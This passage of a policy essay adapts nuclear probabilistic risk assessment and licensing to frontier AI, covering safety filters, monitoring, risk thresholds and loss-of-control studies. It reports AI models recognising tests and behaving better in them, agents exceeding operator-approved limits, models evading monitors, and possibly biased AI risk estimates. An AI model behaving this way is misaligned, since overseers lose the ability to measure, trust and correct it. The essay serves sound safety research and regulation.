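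As in the reactor example, a shared cause of failure would change the result. Suppose that half of the filter's failures come from a disguise that also fools the monitors every time. The frequency of undetected help would rise to 0.055 a year, or about once in 18 years. The AI case also differs from the reactor case because attackers can try again. If each of the ten attackers made 20 independent tries, the chance of getting past the filter at least once would be about 18% rather than 1%. With the original monitoring, undetected help would then occur about once every five and a half years. A developer could reduce this by banning accounts after the first suspicious request, as long as the attackers could not open new ones.

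The category also depends on where the analyst ends the sequence. Undetected help is not yet an attack, because the person would still need materials and laboratory skill. If 1 in 100 people who received such help went on to kill, the frequency of fatal attacks would be 10⁻⁴ a year, at the opposite end of the design basis range. A regulator would have to set one end point for all developers, because otherwise each developer could choose the one that gave the more convenient category.

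### The missing target line

A reactor developer could now compare the event with the frequency-consequence target. NEI could build that target from limits and goals that government agencies had already adopted, but AI has no such settled limits. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by a model's capabilities instead of by probability and harm.

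Thresholds in other industries, which Koessler and colleagues collected, show how much the AI proposals leave open:

| Source | What it limits | Level |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear regulation | Risk of death to a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
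| Koessler and colleagues | Increase in the likelihood of a stated harm | Left for regulators and companies to fill in |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk compared with a model's benefits | Benefits must outweigh risk, with no number |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligent capabilities | Outright ban |

An AI limit would have to cover total harm as well as the risk to each person, so copying an individual risk limit from another industry would not be enough. A one-in-a-million yearly risk of death is small for the few thousand people who live near a reactor. If one AI system exposed all eight billion people to the same risk, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

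The Sanders–Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, avoids the calculation by prohibiting capabilities. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition does not depend on architecture or compute, but it is loose enough that regulators could dispute whether some current models already meet it.

Koessler and colleagues argue that an explicit risk limit would discourage companies from deciding what is acceptable after seeing their own results, and would avoid locking in safety measures too early. They also warn that it would reward artificially low risk estimates. For now, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and would not base a release decision on a risk estimate alone. Their caution resembles the NRC's refusal to treat its target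 line as a legal limit, but the NRC can still rely on separate dose limits.

### Safeguards, layers and the panel

AI companies already match safety measures to specific capabilities. Koessler and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. The LMP method would also sort safeguards by what happens when each is missing. In the invented example, undetected help would occur once a year without the filter and once in ten years without the monitoring. The filter matters more, so it should probably face stricter requirements, such as a reliability target, repeated attacks by outside testers and control over changes. Without an AI equivalent of the target line or the legal dose limit, however, a developer could rank the safeguards but not say which ones a licence had to require.

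Defence in depth applies to AI more easily. A developer could remove dangerous knowledge from the model, filter requests, monitor users, guard the weights and prepare to respond to an incident. It would be difficult to show that these layers are independent, since one model may perform several of them and have the same blind spots in each. Publishing the weights would eliminate some layers, because users could run the model without the developer's filter or monitoring. A licence for such a model could give credit only for safeguards that still worked after publication.

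The LMP's expert panel belongs to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier from outside the company would take on part of that work and could access unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The verifier would be more independent than the nuclear panel but would have a vaguer standard to apply. The panel can check its judgement against dose limits and cumulative risk targets, while the verifier would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could reasonably disagree about that.

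### Who should write the method

AI companies could draft a common method for a regulator to endorse, as the nuclear industry did with NEI 18-04. Schuett and colleagues make the strongest case for this, arguing that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices, while regulators have limited expertise and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, so they want close oversight and an urgent effort to build regulators' skills. A new AI agency would have to judge its first industry method with far less experience than the NRC had.

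Casar objects to relying on companies' own tolerance for risk, which he told reporters "is not how this works in any other industry". The nuclear precedent supports this objection, because although the industry wrote the procedure, government had already decided how much radiation the public could receive. If AI companies wrote a similar method today, they would probably have to choose the acceptable level of risk as well. Under the FRONTIER Act, each large developer would write its own framework, including its own risk thresholds, subject to federal minimum requirements and an annual audit. If those requirements were weak, the companies would in effect be setting their own limits.

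Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups. The European Commission accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Like NEI 18-04, the code is voluntary, and a company may demonstrate compliance by other means. Under its safety chapter, however, each company that signs agrees to define its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. The EU therefore reversed the nuclear arrangement by having outsiders write the procedure and companies propose the limits.

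## Can the risks of frontier AI be estimated well enough?

A limit on risk is useful only if developers can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. In the invented sequence in the previous section, undetected help with a biological weapon had an assumed frequency of once in 100 years, but a real licence would need evidence for every number in the calculation. Researchers have proposed several ways to produce such estimates, and a few have tried them.

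### A PRA adapted to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes the closest AI counterpart to a reactor PRA. A reactor analyst can start from pumps and valves with known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts, so assessors start from four characteristics of the system: its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. They take one item at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while holding the rest constant, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm from the system succeeding at something dangerous as well as from its mistakes. They then write out the worst possibilities as step-by-step scenarios, working forward from the system and backward from the harm.

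Next, assessors estimate the chance of each step, given the steps before it. In the simplest case, they multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Test results can inform the estimates for individual steps. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors would treat that as partial evidence of how often real attackers would succeed.

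The result does not have to be precise. Assessors only place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, eight of which span a factor of ten, for a stated period such as one year or five. They also choose one of six severity levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Two of its columns show the pattern:

| Severity | Deaths (at least) | Risk level if the chance is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Risk level if the chance is 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
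|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Tragic | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Severe | 700 | 5 | 2 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | 7 | 5 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 8 | 7 |

The severity scale also offers one way to compare deaths with financial losses, since it gives a dollar equivalent of $10 million per death at most of its levels.

The table is more lenient toward catastrophes than NEI's target line. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 700 deaths and a 1-in-1-million chance of 3.5 million deaths both get level 5, although the expected number of deaths is 0.7 for the smaller event and 3.5 for the larger. NEI's line would require the larger event to be disproportionately rare. The overall result is the highest level any scenario reaches, so 100 scenarios at level 5 produce the same result as one. A separate matrix shows how many scenarios there are, but there is no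 equivalent of the LMP method's cumulative limits.

Wide bands also leave borderline cases hard to score. The invented sequence ended with fatal attacks at 1 in 10,000 a year, exactly where two bands meet. If such an attack killed 40,000 people, it could score either a 4 or a 5.

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the steps with short examples and supply a workbook, which was an alpha version when users first tested it. They leave it to later studies to test whether different teams reach consistent results, and they acknowledge that risk levels for unprecedented events may not be perfectly reproducible.

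### Why the nuclear version needs changing

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why classical PRA fits AI poorly. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. That is reasonable for a machine with well-understood parts and a limited range of operation, but a language model works in open-ended settings, its decision logic is opaque, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. Wisakanto and several of the paper's other authors build AI risk models, so these criticisms come from people who favour the approach.

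*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, and the paper recommends the same for AI. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. The paper also calls for proof that the most severe harms cannot happen. Nobody can provide such proof for current models, so it recommends research into AI systems that developers can verify are safe.

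This asks for more than the nuclear industry provides, since its deterministic checks do not show that a severe accident is impossible.

### The numbers so far

The most detailed attempt to estimate these risks concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers estimated these factors without AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular benchmark tasks.

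Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, gave estimates for one of the nine risk models, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. To cover all nine models, the researchers used simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional personas. Expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it for seven of the nine models. The two apparent decreases arose partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. For ransomware, the human experts' estimates of the increase were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

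The wording of a question can change an estimate severalfold. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a worksheet that listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who paid and a payment rate of 30%. When the researchers asked for the mean ransom, most simulated experts on one panel started from about $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who paid nothing, while one started from $550,000. After the researchers clarified the wording, every estimate for the lowest capability tier was within 6% of $550,000.

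There is much less data on other risks. Evaluators have no database of biological attacks comparable to those for cyberattacks, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes, so experts have to judge attacks that have never happened. Loss of control also lacks relevant historical data, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts in 37 countries divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk might cause over the next five years. These probabilities concern AI in general, so a regulator could not use them to license a particular model.

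Researchers have instead measured loss of control in simulations. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines observations of a model's behaviour into a single score, which had a correlation of 0.57 with failures in long simulated tasks. The score can help rank models, but it does not measure how often they fail. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports 250 runs in which five models worked in ten domains under high-risk conditions. Depending on the model, loss of control occurred in 30% to 92% of runs, but those rates apply only to the conditions the researchers chose.

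*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives another reason why such rates cannot be used directly in a PRA. Benchmarks stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, and the result does not show whether failures occur because the agent keeps trying to exceed its authority or because the boundary is easy to cross. A failure rate of 40% could mean one attempt per run with a 40% chance of success, or 20 attempts with a chance of about 2.5% each. The difference would matter greatly for an agent that ran ten times as long.

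### Rare events and dependent safeguards

If people use a model a billion times a year, a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year is 10⁻¹³ per use. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate of 10⁻¹³ by testing alone would therefore take about 3×10¹³ failure-free trials, or 30,000 years of use.

Reactor analysts also see too few of their rarest accidents to count them, so they estimate the rates of those accidents by multiplying the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to measure. The same approach could work for the AI sequence, in which the filter misses 1 attempt in 100 and the monitoring staff miss 1 in 10. About 300 failure-free trials would support a claim that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 100, and about 30 would support a claim that the staff miss fewer than 1 in 10.

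Estimating these risks requires data on each safeguard, which outsiders may not have. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. It concludes that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but that developers do not currently provide one.

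Analysts also need to know how failures depend on one another. A request subtle enough to get past the filter may also be hard for human monitors to notice. If the monitors miss half of those requests, the ten attempts a year lead to undetected help 0.05 times a year (10 × 0.01 × 0.5), or once in 20 years instead of once in 100.

Separate tests of the two safeguards would not reveal this, because the monitors would still catch nine in ten ordinary attempts. Testers would have to test the monitors on requests that had already got past the filter. If 1 attempt in 100 gets past it, they would need about 3,000 attempts to collect 30 such requests.

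Murray and colleagues account for dependence between steps by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. Jackson and colleagues say most current risk models assume independence. They see a strong practical case for keeping risk models small, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related and one with ten inputs has 45. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes the testing feasible, but the result can be no more reliable than the evidence about shared failures.

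### Failures that nobody has listed

An estimate of total risk leaves out any scenario the analysts did not think of. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. Jackson and colleagues think many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can help a developer choose between safeguards, but a licensing authority needs to know how large the risk might be.

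Nuclear analysts also have incomplete lists of accident scenarios, and PRA was partly a response to that problem. Touzet and colleagues recount that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 involved a combination of equipment failures and human errors that had been hard to predict with deterministic analysis and that PRA was better suited to modelling. The structured search that Wisakanto and colleagues propose could likewise find scenarios that an informal discussion would miss, although they do not claim that it can fully address unknown risks.

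However a reactor accident begins, radioactive material has to get past a known set of barriers before it can hurt the public, so strengthening those barriers helps even against accidents that designers did not foresee. AI developers lack this advantage because AI can cause harm through text, code, or actions in other people's systems, and no single barrier covers them all.

Incident reports could fill some of the gaps by adding real failures to the list. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* recounts that developers disclosed a series of cases between May and September 2026 in which agents exceeded the limits their operators had approved. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that developers may publicise successes and leave out failures.

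### Attackers and models that recognise tests

The American PRA standard for water-cooled reactors excludes sabotage. The NRC handles it separately by specifying the kinds of attacker a plant must be able to resist. An AI risk assessment that left out attackers would miss most of the danger from weapons and cybercrime.

A fixed failure rate is difficult to apply to a filter because attackers learn. A pump that fails once in 100 demands will probably keep failing at about that rate, but a person who finds a way past a filter can reuse it and tell others. If a reliable method became public, the filter's failure rate could rise from 0.01 to nearly 1, and undetected help would become about 100 times as frequent even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

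The cyber risk models show that analysts can at least account for the number, effort and skill of attackers, but the underlying data is poor. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers reveal little about their failures and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers also change tactics. The Clop ransomware group used to encrypt and steal its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it.

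Testing assumes that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, extra trials only give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, which is lower than its failure rate in use. Participants in the workshop raised this concern about benchmark data, and Touzet and colleagues expect risk models to become less reliable if AI models routinely hide their abilities. Simulated experts could have the same weakness, since an AI model might bias its estimates of the risk from systems like itself.

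Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, examining a model's internal workings and monitoring it after release. None of these guarantees that the model will behave in use as it did in testing. A more cautious analyst would give no credit for the model's good behaviour and count only the safeguards outside it.

### Many copies and frequent releases

A yearly risk estimate that covers every running copy of a model has to allow for several copies failing at once, as the LMP method does for reactors at the same plant. An earthquake or a power cut may affect several reactors on one site, while copies of a model can fail together because they have the same weights and therefore the same flaws.

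Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of an AI model, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a damaging failure in a year. If they fail independently, about one copy will fail each year. If a single flaw makes them all fail together, all 1,000 will fail about once in 1,000 years, with no failures in the other years. The average is one failure a year in both cases, but 1,000 simultaneous failures could overwhelm any response. If analysts counted the whole deployment as one plant, they would have to consider that case, but they still would not know how likely it is. Wisakanto and colleagues single out correlated failures across AI systems as a crucial subject for research.

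Estimates also go out of date. Murray and colleagues designed their risk models to account for this by linking risk to benchmark scores, so that a new score produces a new estimate. This stops working once AI systems can solve every task in the benchmark, because the score can't rise any further even if capabilities keep improving. Defenders and attackers also adapt, and Jackson and colleagues report doubts about whether the field has the resources to keep up.

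Wisakanto and colleagues suggest reassessing a system after a major update, when someone discovers a new way to exploit it, and at scheduled intervals. That would keep the assessment current but would not show that it was accurate. Analysts can check flood predictions against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that concern Jackson and colleagues have not happened, so predictions about them cannot be checked in the same way. Researchers can still validate parts of a risk model, or vary its inputs to see which change the result.

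### Licensing without reliable frequencies

If regulators could not trust the estimated frequencies, they could not compare a scenario with a target line or dismiss it as too rare to matter. They could still require a developer to show that a system withstands prescribed failures, whatever their probability. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, must show that a plane can climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, does not accept PRA as evidence because nobody can verify the probabilities. It relies on facts that inspectors can check, such as test results and the origin of materials.

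Touzet and colleagues consider a fixed list of accidents unworkable for AI at present because general-purpose models can behave in too many ways and can find ways around rules, and because nobody can directly test some catastrophic risks, such as loss of control. These are good reasons not to treat passing a test based on such a list as proof of safety, but a regulator could still refuse a licence to a system that failed. The list might include a broken filter, stolen weights, and a model trying to evade its monitors.

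*The Missing Boundary* suggests what such a test could show. When the researchers restored the missing constraints, the violations they had observed disappeared. That result is informative even if nobody knows how often the dangerous conditions arise. But each model had only 50 runs in the main experiment, and even 50 runs without a violation would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

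Developers could also still classify safeguards, because classification depends more on how the safeguards rank than on exact values. In the invented sequence, losing the filter would lead to ten times as much undetected help as losing the monitoring, whether there were ten attackers a year or 10,000. The number of attackers is the least certain value in the calculation, but it does not affect the ranking. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, which may produce very different estimates of expected damage and still rank the same safeguard as most helpful.

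Layered defence does not depend on precise frequencies either. A regulator could adopt the LMP requirement for at least two independent features against each serious event, then have testers disable one layer and attack the rest. Safeguards that use different methods, and that different people control, are less likely to share a weakness. Part 53 already allows reactor developers to use systematic evaluations other than probabilistic risk assessment. An AI regulator that did the same would have to judge how many layers were enough without being able to quantify the remaining risk.
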